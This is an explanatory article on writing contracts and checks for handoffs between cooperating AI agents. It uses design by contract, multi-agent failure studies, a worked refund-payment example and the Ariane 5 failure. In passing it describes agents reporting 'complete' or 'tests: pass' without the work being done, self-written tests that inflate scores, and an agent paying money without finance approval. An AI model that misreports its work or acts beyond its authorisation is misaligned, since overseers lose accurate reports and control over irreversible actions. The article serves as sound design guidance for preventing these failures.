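# Contracts and Checks at Handoffs Between Cooperating AI Agents

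## What a handoff and a contract are

A handoff is the transfer of work from one agent to another, with the information and responsibility that go with it. AI agents are language models that use tools, such as a database or a payment system, and choose their next step themselves. When several agents share a task, each builds on another's work, often without seeing how it was done. A contract is an explicit statement of what each side of a handoff must supply and may rely on. Programmers have written contracts between the parts of a program since the 1980s. Most of the idea also applies to agents, though some of its assumptions do not hold for them.

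### Agents and the work they pass on

Definitions of "agent" vary. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* separates workflows, in which program code fixes the order of the steps, from agents, in which the model directs the process and picks its own tools. The guide also describes a central model, the orchestrator, that splits up a task, gives the parts to other models, the workers, and combines their results. Many developers call the workers subagents. An ordinary program can also be an orchestrator if it divides the task, assigns the parts and decides when the next part may start.

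Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation assigns responsibility and authority as well as dividing up the task, and so raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. A worker that holds the credentials for a payment system can spend money, but the handoff has to establish whether it is meant to make a particular payment now.

Every handoff has a sender, which passes work on, and a receiver, which takes it over. The sender usually writes a handoff note for the receiver, as free text or as a structured record, and what the note must contain depends on the kind of work being handed over. When an orchestrator assigns a task, the worker relies on the description of the task's aim, inputs and limits. When the worker returns a deliverable (the file, data or change in the world that the orchestrator asked for), the orchestrator must rely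 on work it did not do. An agent that takes over unfinished work needs the original task, and it also needs to know which steps its predecessor finished, which it left half done, and which would do harm if repeated.

Some developer documentation uses "handoff" more narrowly. In OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, a handoff happens only when a specialist agent takes control of the conversation. If a manager agent calls the specialist but remains responsible for the reply, the specialist counts as a tool. Docker's *Handoff Tool* makes the same distinction. Its handoff tool lets the receiving agent continue directly with the user, while a different tool delegates a sub-task and collects the result. The distinction matters for deciding which agent must answer the user, but the wider sense of "handoff" covers both patterns because in each, one agent depends on what another has told it.

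### Design by contract

Bertrand Meyer developed the theory of contracts between parts of a program, and explains it in *Applying “Design by Contract”* (1992) with the example of a Paris courier. The client must provide a package of at most 5 kilograms, with no dimension over 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours. Each side's obligation usually benefits the other. The client gets a fast delivery, and the courier never has to deal with a package that is too big or unpaid. Meyer also rules out hidden clauses, so a client who has met the listed conditions is entitled to the delivery.

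In a program, the client is the code that calls a function, and the supplier is the function. The contract between them has three parts. A precondition must be true before the work starts, a postcondition must be true when it has finished, and an invariant must stay true throughout the life of the object they work on.

The Eiffel tutorial *I2E* illustrates preconditions, postconditions and invariants with a bank account that has a minimum balance. The precondition of its "withdraw" function is that the sum withdrawn is not negative and does not exceed the balance minus the minimum. The postcondition is that the new balance equals the old balance minus the sum. The invariant is that the balance never falls below the minimum. If the account holds 500 euros and the minimum is 100, a request for 300 euros meets the precondition, and the function must leave exactly 200. A request for 450 euros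 breaks the precondition, so the contract does not guarantee any result.

| | Must ensure | May rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | The sum lies between zero and the balance minus the minimum | The balance has fallen by exactly that sum |
| Function "withdraw" | The balance falls by exactly that sum | No request is negative or larger than the account can bear |

This division also determines who is at fault. For Meyer, a broken precondition reveals a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition reveals a bug in the function. This helps when something goes wrong between two agents, since each can plausibly blame the other.

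The usual notation for such a promise is {P} C {Q}: if P is true before the command C starts, Q is true when C has finished. It descends from the computer scientist Tony Hoare. In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, wrote it as P {Q} R, with the program in the braces. With b for the balance before the withdrawal, b′ for the balance after it, m for the minimum and s for the sum, the example becomes:

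```
{0 ≤ s ≤ b − m}  withdraw(s)  {b′ = b − s}
```

Since s is at most b − m, the new balance b − s is at least m, so the invariant holds. Without the precondition, the function could satisfy its postcondition and still overdraw the account.

The notation leaves out two things that matter more for agents than for a one-line function. First, Hoare pointed out that the promise covers only programs that finish. An agent that searches forever never breaks its postcondition, so it needs a separate deadline. Second, the postcondition above covers only the balance, so a version of "withdraw" that also changed the account owner's name would still satisfy it. Few programmers would worry about this in a function they can read at a glance, but an agent with write access to a customer database can change many things the postcondition doesn't mention. The invariants in a contract between agents therefore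 have to include what the worker must leave unchanged.

An invariant holds between operations, but most useful work breaks it for a while. Meyer (2016), in *Class invariants*, compares invariants to the rule of a shared office kitchen, where people may expect a clean sink when they arrive and must leave a clean one, but what they do while cooking is up to them. An agent that takes over unfinished work arrives partway through an operation, so it has to check whether the invariant holds rather than assume it does.

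### Where agents differ from functions

Hoare assumed that anyone can in principle deduce what a program will do from its text, but nobody can do this in practice for a request to a language model. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) keeps Hoare's contract but replaces the program C with the call to the model, including the prompt. Its postconditions are rules about which replies the surrounding program accepts before anything else uses them. The postcondition Q therefore has to be checked after each run, whereas Hoare wanted to prove it once for all runs.

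*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that contracts for agents must allow for uncertainty, and for effects that depend on conditions the agent cannot fully observe. Meyer had already described a simple case of this. He wanted either the caller or the function to check each condition, never both, because duplicate checks add code and more code means more bugs. But he noted that this is difficult when several processes run at once. A caller may check that a queue has room, only for another caller to fill the last place, so the first caller's request fails even though it did everything right. Agents that share live databases face this problem most of the time. For them, a second check just before the action is often worthwhile, even though it duplicates the first.

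An incomplete contract can still be useful. Eiffel Software's *Building bug-free O-O software* accepts specifications that are not exhaustive, and reports that stating what a component should do helps a surprising amount in getting it done. This is a vendor's experience with ordinary software, without measurements, but the reasoning is sound enough, because a worker is unlikely to meet a requirement that nobody has stated.

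### Integration testing and hospital handoffs

A contract describes what should happen where two components meet, and integration testing, a branch of software engineering, checks whether it does. A unit test runs one component alone, while an integration test runs several together and examines what passes between them. Two components can each pass their own tests and still fail together, for instance because one writes dates with the day first and the other reads the month first. Agent builders can adopt the field's habit of testing the connection itself. They can also use its techniques, such as replacing a neighbouring component with a simple stand-in or testing whether a component rejects deliberately faulty input.

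Hospital shift changes are a closer comparison in some ways. One clinician passes patients to another in free-form language, under time pressure, and often with a treatment half finished. Both are intelligent, and either may fill a gap with a reasonable guess that happens to be wrong. Researchers have studied what gets lost in these conversations and tried remedies, including fixed structures for the note and the read-back, in which the receiver restates what they understood and the sender confirms or corrects it. Clinicians forget and tire in ways that agents do not, so a remedy that works on a ward is worth testing with agents but may not work for them.

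### Finishing the task and getting it right

An orchestrator has to know when a worker has finished, which is easy to confuse with knowing that the work is good. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of agreement, coordination contracts and verification contracts. A coordination contract establishes that the worker followed the agreed procedure and reached a declared end state. A verification contract would establish that the output is correct and sufficient for its purpose.

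Their example is a schematic orchestrator for programming agents. It treats a session as complete when the worker's output contains the word "COMPLETE", no tasks remain open, and it has received at least two confirmations. A worker can meet all these conditions in good faith with code that does not compile. Another fragment accepts a delivery if it contains the text "tests: pass". The orchestrator cannot tell whether the worker ran the tests before writing that text.

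Romanchuk and Bondar do not regard this as a programming error, because such orchestrators are meant to manage the flow of work. The trouble starts when a later step takes completion as evidence of quality. Their paper is a conceptual argument, mainly about human reviewers who must approve more changes than they can understand, and it contains no measurements of how often completed work is wrong. Completion and quality are distinct whatever that rate is, but how much checking is worth doing depends on it.

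Public standards for communication between agents, such as A2A (Agent2Agent), have the same limit. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that A2A assumes the agent at the other end is opaque. The caller gets a card describing the agent, a task identifier and the task's states, but cannot see the agent's tools, memory or plan. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* documentation for tasks defines the state "completed" to mean that the task has finished successfully, but this success is only what the worker reports. An orchestrator must look at the deliverable to learn more.

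A gate is a check that must pass before later work may use a deliverable. Anthropic also uses the word for programmed checks between the steps of a workflow. A gate gives a false pass when it accepts bad work and a false alarm when it fails to accept good work. Making a gate stricter usually reduces false passes but increases false alarms.

### The refund run

Suppose that an online shop has overcharged some customers through a billing fault and wants to refund them. An orchestrator divides the task among three workers: agent A lists the affected customers, agent B computes each refund, and agent C pays the refunds. The correct result is 1,240 customers owed a total of 48,300 euros, or about 39 euros each. The shop's rules require its finance department to approve the refunds before any money is paid, and the department has not approved them.

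The first handoff is the assignment to A. The instruction "List the customers affected by the billing fault" doesn't specify whether to include someone who has since closed the account, or whether to list someone with two faulty orders once or twice. A will choose, and nobody else will learn that there was a choice unless the assignment requires A to report it.

A's list then goes to B. If A has entered fifteen customers twice and missed fifteen others, the list still has 1,240 rows, and a gate that only counts rows gives a false pass. B cannot detect the missing customers because the list is its only source of information about the fault. It will calculate all 1,240 refunds correctly, but fifteen will be duplicates and the fifteen missing customers will have none.

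At the handoff from B to C, errors begin to cost money. If B writes amounts in cents and C reads them as euros, 48,300 euros become 4.83 million. An amount that was right when B computed it can also be wrong an hour later because an employee has since refunded that customer by hand. And B may end its note with "all refunds complete and ready to pay", which is true of B's own part, but C can easily read it as permission to pay. Tomašev and colleagues warn that in chains like this one, from A to B to C, a small misunderstanding at the start travels all the way down if each agent carries out any request that breaks no hard rule. They also call for tighter control over irreversible actions, and a payment to 1,240 strangers is nearly irreversible.

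An ordinary precondition is not enough to handle the missing approval. In Meyer's theory, an unmet precondition releases the supplier from its duties but does not forbid it to act. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the contract assumes that a policy service provides valid authorization information, and the agent guarantees to keep refunds within the authorized limit. An agent complies with such a contract if it keeps the guarantee or if the assumption fails. Read literally, this would let the agent refund any amount when the authorization is missing. The shop does not want that, so C itself must guarantee that it makes no payment without approval. The missing approval is then a blocker, which is an unmet condition that forbids an action until someone resolves it.

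C's report to the orchestrator is also a handoff. C may declare the task complete once it has submitted 1,240 payments, although the bank rejects a dozen of them the next morning. Or C may stop after 700 payments, and the orchestrator may start a replacement. A replacement that receives only the original assignment will begin at the top of the list and pay 700 people twice. A log of the payments helps, but if C stopped after sending a payment and before recording it, the log will show 700 payments when the bank has made 701.

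## Deciding whether to hand off, and where to divide the task

Even when nothing goes wrong in a handoff, one agent has to write a note, another has to read it, and whatever the sender knew but left out is lost. Handoffs also allow errors that a single agent could not make. Dividing a task is therefore worthwhile only if the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, and the evidence on when they do is mixed.

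### What goes wrong in teams of agents

A common reference for these errors is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* from traces, which are full records of what the agents in a run wrote and did. The traces came from seven existing multi-agent frameworks. Human experts studied 150 of them, named the failures they saw and sharpened the definitions until annotators working separately mostly agreed (Cohen's kappa was 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model then labelled the full set of more than 1,600 traces. The taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three categories, with these shares of all the failures labelled:

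| Category | Share | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating a step (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the role specification (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.8%) |
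| Verification | 23.5% | Verifying incorrectly (9.1%), verifying incompletely or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

These percentages are shares of failures, so they don't show how often a team fails. They also include failures that don't involve a handoff, since an agent can repeat a step or act against its own reasoning without a partner. *ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) re-examined traces labeled "misalignment between agents". In 258 of the 423 traces it first listed, the supposed partner only ran the other agent's code. Of 242 traces it then examined from other frameworks, just 39 clearly showed one agent disregarding what another knew or intended. The 32.3% therefore overstates how often agents misunderstood each other.

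The traces also come from old models: GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and early Claude, Qwen and CodeLlama models. Weak checking is still a problem in newer ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to newer models, and there approving a wrong result was the failure that best separated failed runs from successful ones. It occurred in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. Other failure modes depend on how the team is built. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), when each agent keeps its own private context, lost history and repeated steps disappear from the list and new failures arise, such as an agent never finding out what another can do.

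When agents debate, success depends heavily on whether they recover from errors. In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer with 500 that ended in a right one. Even among the successful debates, 91% contained at least one error, and reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. But agents failed to recover from an error in 94% of the failed debates and only 37% of the successful ones.

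Enlarging the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but letting the agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Pitre and colleagues also found that teams built on a single model had fewer communication failures but more recovery failures, which suggests that their members tend to miss the same errors. All the debaters were open-weight models, some very small, and none was handing over part of a larger job, so the percentages will not apply to an orchestrator and its workers. Still, some error is likely in any long run, and the outcome depends heavily on whether anyone catches it.

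### When every agent is right and the result is wrong

A team of agents can fail even when no single agent makes a mistake. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) describes a planner, an executor and a verifier that share a limit of 20 commands. Each has good reasons for every command it runs, but none is responsible for the limit, and together they run about three times as many commands as allowed. They exceeded the limit in all five runs, and in four out of five when they could see the live count. They stayed within it only when the program around them kept the count and refused the twenty-first command. Five runs per condition is very few, but this remedy doesn't depend on the statistics, because the program makes it impossible to exceed the limit.

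Heng also proves a limit on agents with incomplete information. If several states of the world look identical to an agent, it will behave the same way in all of them, so it can guarantee a valid action only if some action is valid in every one. If there are k such states and no action is valid in more than one, the best possible guess succeeds with probability 1/k. Heng tested this with three possible histories of a shared setting. A frontier model solved all 40 tasks when it could see the deciding event, but only 12 to 17 when it could not. Guessing would solve about 13. Longer reasoning, extra roles and majority votes did not significantly help, but adding one sentence that stated the event brought the score back to 40.

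Agent B in the refund run is in this position when A's list leaves customers out. A more capable model in B's place would do no better. B needs another source of information, such as the number of faulty orders in the billing system.

Checking each handoff separately can miss errors that show up only across the whole network. For example, three agents might record the length of a beam in metres, millimetres and inches, and one of them might convert with 25 millimetres to the inch instead of 25.4. Each conversion looks plausible, but a length of one metre becomes 1.016 metres once it has been converted through all three units and back to metres. In Heng's experiments, agents that merged data from partial views left hidden contradictions in 9 of 40 tasks. Pairwise checks found none of these contradictions, but a check across the whole network removed them all.

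This kind of contradiction can arise only when the links between agents form a loop. If an orchestrator holds all the shared information and deals with each worker separately, there is no loop, and pairwise checks are enough to catch it. Someone must still be responsible for any shared total. If the shop split the payments among three agents, each could stay within a sensible limit while together they paid out more than the finance department had approved.

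### One agent compared with a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. They used nine models, the strongest from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave every arrangement the same tools and total number of iterations. On financial analysis, a team with an orchestrator, whose workers could search news and company filings in parallel, scored 0.631 against 0.349 for the single agent, a relative gain of 80.8%. On a planning task set in Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent.

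The Minecraft traces show why. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item. The team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third, although the recipe took one lookup and every agent could already see the inventory. Across the benchmarks, adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. This is only a rule of thumb, because the statistical model behind it explains 37% of the variation in performance.

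Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked without contact and 4.4-fold in teams with an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the length of the traces. The teams' task failure rate was only 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

Teams have a harder time when two agents program as equals. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents, each adding one feature to a shared codebase, with a single agent adding both. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on 25% of 652 tasks, about half the single agent's rate. On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four. Letting agents exchange messages reduced conflicting edits but did not raise the success rate. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines without ever discussing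 what values their code should use. The researchers read 50 failed runs and attributed 42% to an agent that had been told its partner's plan but acted as if the partner were not following it.

Newer models have narrowed this gap. *Relic* (2026) reports CooperBench results for GPT-5.5: 55.5% for one agent, 50.5% for two agents working as equals, and 61.8% for a team with a lead. Removing faulty tasks does not change the order. A lead can therefore help even when the single agent scores above the 45% line, though the benefit tends to shrink as the single agent gets better. In *TeamBench* (2026), separating a team's roles raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 20 percentage points, but raised the stronger Claude Opus 4.7's by only 2.2. Dividing the work is more harmful when the agents serve different users. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) found that one agent acting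 for everyone beat such teams in all four environments tested.

Many of the gains reported for teams of agents also come from computing power that a single agent could have used. A fair comparison lets the single agent answer several times and take a majority vote. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies this way. Teams had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, and in 53 of these the lead disappeared against repeated answers. In one of the studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote over five answers 74.7%. *PACE* also proves that messages cannot add information if every agent already has the same evidence. Messages can still prompt more thinking, but so can running the single agent for longer. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team of planner,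 executor and critic had two to three times the compute of a single agent and only tied with it.

There is also good evidence for dividing work among teams of agents. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 12 long tasks in which a program scores every attempt and only the best one counts. A hundred agents in ten teams of ten beat a hundred separate agents on 10 of the tasks. They also beat a single team of a hundred on all four tasks used for that comparison. But the team members shared discoveries on a forum instead of handing work along a chain, and adding a manager to assign the work lowered the scores. The method also needs an automatic scorer and attempts that do no harm when they fail. The shop has no such scorer, and it can't make a customer payment ten times and keep only the best result.

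*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) studies a case closer to ordinary delegation. Agents from the GPT-5.6 family had to recreate a program that they could run but whose code they could not read. Teams beat a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. A lead that delegated only the exploration and planning, then wrote and checked the code itself, did as well as a lead that delegated throughout, at half the cost. Delegating planning to cheap workers helped, but delegating programming to them gave worse results than the lead achieved alone. However, the best work to delegate depended on the task. On a benchmark that supplied the program's structure in advance, delegating the programming helped most.

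Together, these results support delegation when workers can gather different information in parallel and report to one agent that stays responsible. They give little reason to split a sequence of dependent steps that one agent can already do well.

### The arithmetic of an unchecked chain

Suppose a task has six steps, each succeeds 95% of the time, and the result is right only if all six succeed. Without checks between steps, the chance of success is 0.95⁶, or 73.5%. For the whole chain to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed 99.1% of the time.

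This calculation assumes that a failure at one step makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. The general formula uses conditional probabilities:

```
P(all six) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1 succeeded) × … × P(step 6 | steps 1–5 succeeded)
```

If each of the six steps has an average success rate of 95% inside the chain, the whole chain succeeds between 70% and 95% of the time, depending on how often steps fail in the same run. The rate is 70% if no two steps ever fail together, because the six 5% risks then add up to 30%, and 95% if all six always fail together. Agents built on the same model may fail on the same difficult cases, which moves the rate towards 95%.

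A more serious problem is that the 95% usually comes from testing each step alone, with clean input. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, concludes that failures compound non-linearly as tasks get longer, and that doing well on the parts does not reliably lead to success on the whole task. If the success rate falls by one point per step, from 95% at the first to 90% at the sixth, the chain succeeds only 62.6% of the time. A later agent can also correct an earlier one's mistake. If B drops the duplicates from A's list, the run recovers from an error that multiplying the success rates would count as a failed run.

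The steps carry these risks whether one agent performs them or six do, and handoffs add more. If five handoffs connect the six steps, and each conveys everything the next agent needs 98% of the time, the 73.5% chance of success falls to 66.4%. But each handoff is also a natural place for a gate, and a gate that catches enough errors can raise the chance of success by more than the handoff lowers it.

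### Dividing until each part can be checked

Tomašev and colleagues propose contract-first decomposition, in which an orchestrator may delegate part of a task only if someone can verify its outcome precisely. If the output would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the orchestrator keeps dividing that part until every piece matches an available check, such as an automated test.

For example, A's assignment, "List the customers affected by the billing fault", is hard to verify because a reader of the list cannot see who is missing. The orchestrator can divide it into two tasks, writing a rule for who counts as affected and running that rule against the order database. A person can then read the rule in a minute and object if it leaves out closed accounts, while a program can check the results by running the query again and comparing the rows.

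Tomašev and colleagues offer their proposal as a framework, without experiments, and it has limits. Each further division of a task adds a handoff, and some work gets no easier to check in smaller pieces. For example, judging whether an apology to customers strikes the right tone requires reading the whole letter. Heng's results also show that parts can pass their own checks and still not fit together. A sensible rule is to divide a task only where at least one of the resulting pieces becomes easier to check, and to keep a check on the combined result. Work that is hard to check can stay with one agent, with a person reviewing the outcome if it matters enough.

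Besides verifiability, three of the task characteristics that Tomašev and colleagues list also affect where to divide a task. Reversibility matters most just before an action that nobody can undo, because an error is still easy to fix at that point and may not be afterward. A draft email can therefore stay with the agent that wrote it, but there should be a boundary before it is sent.

It is often better not to divide a task where the receiver would need most of what the sender has learned, because the handoff note will be long and will probably still omit something. A better place to divide is where little information has to pass between the agents, such as a table with defined columns. Dividing a task can also make sense when the context includes private data that the next agent doesn't need to see.

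A handoff adds writing, reading and checking as well as extra model calls. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "complexity floor", below which a task is too short, predictable and unimportant to justify the overhead of delegation. A rough estimate is often enough to decide. The mix-up of cents and euros would cost the shop about 4.78 million euros. Even at odds of one in a thousand, the expected loss is roughly 4,800 euros, many times what a boundary with a check on the total costs. Using one agent or two to compile the list does not affect any loss of comparable size.

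### Where to divide the refund run

These considerations lead to different answers at different points in the run:

| Possible cut | What can verify the part before it | What must cross | Worth making? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between writing the rule and running it | A person reads the rule | One paragraph | Yes |
| Between listing customers and computing refunds | A comparison with the billing records | Every row, plus the reasons behind doubtful cases | Only if the two need different data or access |
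| Between computing refunds and paying them | A recalculation of the amounts and the total | Recipient, amount, currency and approval | Yes |
| Between several agents that share the payments | Nothing, until someone combines their records | The remaining budget and who has already received money | Only if a program owns both |

The case for having one agent do everything up to the payment is fairly strong. A table of 1,240 rows is small, and the steps depend on each other. An agent that has traced the billing fault knows why it included a closed account and what one customer's two faulty orders mean for the refund, whereas B gets only what A wrote down. A single agent also doesn't have to explain its units to another agent. It would cost less, and on a task this simple it would probably perform well above the level at which Kim and colleagues saw teams stop helping. Computing the refunds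 may not need an agent at all if a short program can apply the pricing rules.

The same reasoning does not extend to paying. A single agent working without checks is still exposed to the risks of every step, and if its list is wrong, it will probably repeat the same misunderstanding when it reviews the list. It would also hold the payment credentials from the start, while it was still working out who was owed what. A handoff before the payment lets a program compare the total with the billing records and gives the finance department a fixed list to approve. These checks are useful even if the agent that pays is no better at paying than the agent that made the list.

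On these grounds, the shop's best default would be to have one agent make the list and compute the amounts, with payment as a separate step. But the shop has a reason to keep three agents, because the division limits what a mistaken agent can see or do. Only A may read the full order histories, B works with the accounting rules and needs no names or addresses, and only C can move money. However, B must then rely on a list it cannot fully check, and C on amounts it did not compute.

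## What the contract should say

The orchestrator therefore has to write down what each agent may rely on. The programmer and blogger Willison quotes Anthropic's advice from June 2025 that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. UT Austin's *Sequential subagents*, a set of lecture slides, lists nearly the same four fields and includes a budget and a stop rule in the boundaries. These fields are probably enough for a subagent that looks something up. A handoff that leads to a payment needs more, because the inputs can change while the worker is running and the worker can fail halfway.

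### The fields and the failures they prevent

The objective should include what the result is for. B could compute refunds with or without subtracting amounts an employee has already refunded by hand, and it needs to know that C will pay out the results to choose correctly. The orchestrator may not know the purpose well either. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) asked models to build agents for a simulated business user who gave details only on request. The best model, Claude Opus 5, drew out only 65% of the requirements. An orchestrator that misses requirements in this way can't include them in the contract.

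The contract should state each input's source and version. If A corrects its list after B has started, B may compute from the old list while the finance department reviews the new one. The inputs also have to be complete, because a worker often sees nothing else. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), where agents write computer-checked proofs, workers cannot see the orchestrator's conversation and act only on the instructions, notes and files they get. The notes can list statements known to be false, with counterexamples, so that workers don't try to prove them.

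Preconditions tell the worker when to refuse an input. If a customer appears twice in A's list, B should send the list back. Without that instruction, B may well drop one of the rows or add them together, and carry on.

The contract has to state the deliverable's format exactly. Srivastava and colleagues divided each build between an orchestrator and a programming agent that saw only the orchestrator's written instructions. In about 10% of builds, the exact names of the input and output fields went missing, though this did not happen with the strongest models. Small mismatches can be very damaging. One agent, built by Claude Haiku 4.5, expected a field called "message" where the benchmark supplied "messages", and failed before its first test case. Another, built by Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviewed documents and returned the violations it found but not the required yes-or-no verdict, so its output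 broke the format on all 50 cases in each of three trials.

A file can have the right columns and the wrong numbers, so the contract also needs postconditions about the content. The worker should not write them. Srivastava and colleagues let models write their own tests and use them to improve their agents. In the Claude Opus 4.8 builds they analysed, scores rose by an average of 16.9 points on these tests but only 3.2 on the benchmark's hidden tests.

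The contract should name the few things a worker may change and forbid the rest. Listing everything the worker must leave unchanged is impractical, especially when other processes may change the same data at the same time. B may change only a single output folder.

Permissions should cover everything the task requires and nothing else, because extra permissions are dangerous and missing ones can prevent the agent from doing its job. In another *AppSci-Bench* build, the written policy for a banking agent described how to handle disputes, but the agent lacked the tool for looking up card transactions. In one conversation, it verified the customer's identity and recognised the type of dispute, but had to transfer the customer without filing the dispute.

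A budget limits what a run can cost, and a deadline limits how long others must wait for it. A deadline also determines when an obligation counts as broken. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* treats an obligation as open as long as a later response could still fulfil it. If B must report any customer it cannot price but has no deadline for doing so, its silence is not a breach while B is still running.

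Stop rules end work that has become pointless, even if some of the budget is left. According to the passage Willison quotes, some of Anthropic's early agents searched the web endlessly for sources that did not exist. A limit of three fruitless searches would have stopped them much sooner than a budget.

Finally, the worker needs a way to report that it has failed or only partly succeeded. *ScopeAct* (Zhang, 2026) measured how much this matters on 348 smartphone tasks. A large model divides each task into subgoals, each with a completion condition such as "stop when the saved expense is displayed" and any exact text to enter. A smaller, cheaper model then chooses the taps and swipes. It can return DONE, or BREAK if it cannot continue, and a program interrupts it if it gets stuck or takes 12 actions on one subgoal. After an interruption, the large model examines the screen and revises the plan.

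This system completed 96.3% of the tasks. When Zhang ended each run at its first interruption, success fell to 60.3%. Removing the program's automatic interruptions lowered it only to 95.1%. In the full system, the small model made 296 of the 414 calls for help. A failure report is therefore very useful if the orchestrator acts on it, but the worker has to send it. An open-weight model in the small model's role returned BREAK 0.02 times per task instead of 0.85, and completed 89.9% of the tasks.

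### How contracts join

Two contracts can be joined if everything the later worker needs is true by the time it starts. If P is a precondition and Q a postcondition, B's result is enough for C when Q(B) ⇒ P(C), meaning any delivery that satisfies B's postcondition also satisfies C's precondition. *ECM Contracts* (2026), which gives rules for joining software modules in robots, also requires that units match, that the modules together need no more resources than are available, and that their recovery strategies do not conflict.

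In the refund run, B can supply the amounts but not the finance department's approval, so the orchestrator has to find a source for each part of C's precondition. The information from each source must still be correct when C starts.

The following two contracts do not join, although each is reasonable by itself:

```
B's postcondition:   amount = refund in euros           39.00
C's precondition:    amount = refund in whole cents     3900
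```

Both amounts are numbers, so a format that only requires a number will accept either. If C requires whole numbers, it will reject a refund of 38.95 but may accept one of 39.00 and pay the customer 39 cents. If C rounds the amounts, every payment goes through and the shop refunds about 483 euros instead of 48,300. To fix this, B can deliver cents, or the orchestrator can insert a conversion step with its own contract. Calling the field "amount_cents" makes the mistake less likely, but B can still enter 39 for a refund of 39 euros.

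Joining works differently when a worker delegates part of its own task. Suppose B passes the customers with two faulty orders to a helper, D. The orchestrator has a contract only with B, so B may demand no more from the orchestrator because of D, and must deliver no less. For the part that D takes over, this requires:

```
P(B) ⇒ P(D)    D accepts every input that B agreed to accept
Q(D) ⇒ Q(B)    D's result satisfies everything that B promised
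```

If D handles only orders from the current year, it breaks the first condition, because B's contract has no such limit. If D rounds refunds to whole euros, it breaks the second. B can fix either problem by doing some of the work itself, but it can't pass the problem back to the orchestrator. Meyer applies the same rule to subcontractors in programs.

For ordinary code, such implications can support a proof about the whole chain. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) argues that this kind of proof does not transfer directly to agents, because their specifications are prompts and their behaviour is partly random. Checking that the contracts fit together can show that a plan is coherent, and it takes little effort because it can happen before any agent runs. But B may still break its promise in a particular run, so someone also has to check what B delivers.

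### Ariane 5 and the unstated assumption

Contracts are especially important when someone reuses a component in a new setting. In the best-known example, the Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded on its first flight on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to a guidance unit whose software came from Ariane 4. The software was still running a calculation, unnecessary after lift-off, that converted a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number had always fitted on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the number became too large and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier.

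The engineers had considered this kind of error and protected four of the seven variables at risk. They left the other three unprotected, including this one, because they believed that those were physically limited or had a large safety margin. But the source code did not mention this reasoning. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit on that trajectory.

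In *Design by Contract*, Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) blame the crash on the lack of a contract and call reuse without one "sheer folly". They propose a precondition in the code that limits the number to a stated maximum. They believe this would probably have prevented the crash, because reviewers would have checked every use of the software against the precondition and found the conflict.

Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "The lessons of Ariane"*, disputes this. The precondition that Jézéquel and Meyer wrote takes an integer, but the rocket's software failed while producing that integer, so the check would have come too late. The precondition also allows any negative number, however large. Even a correct precondition would have helped only if a reviewer had known the new trajectory, which the specification omitted, and tests with Ariane 4 data would have passed. Garlington adds that writing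 and reviewing such conditions takes time away from other safety work.

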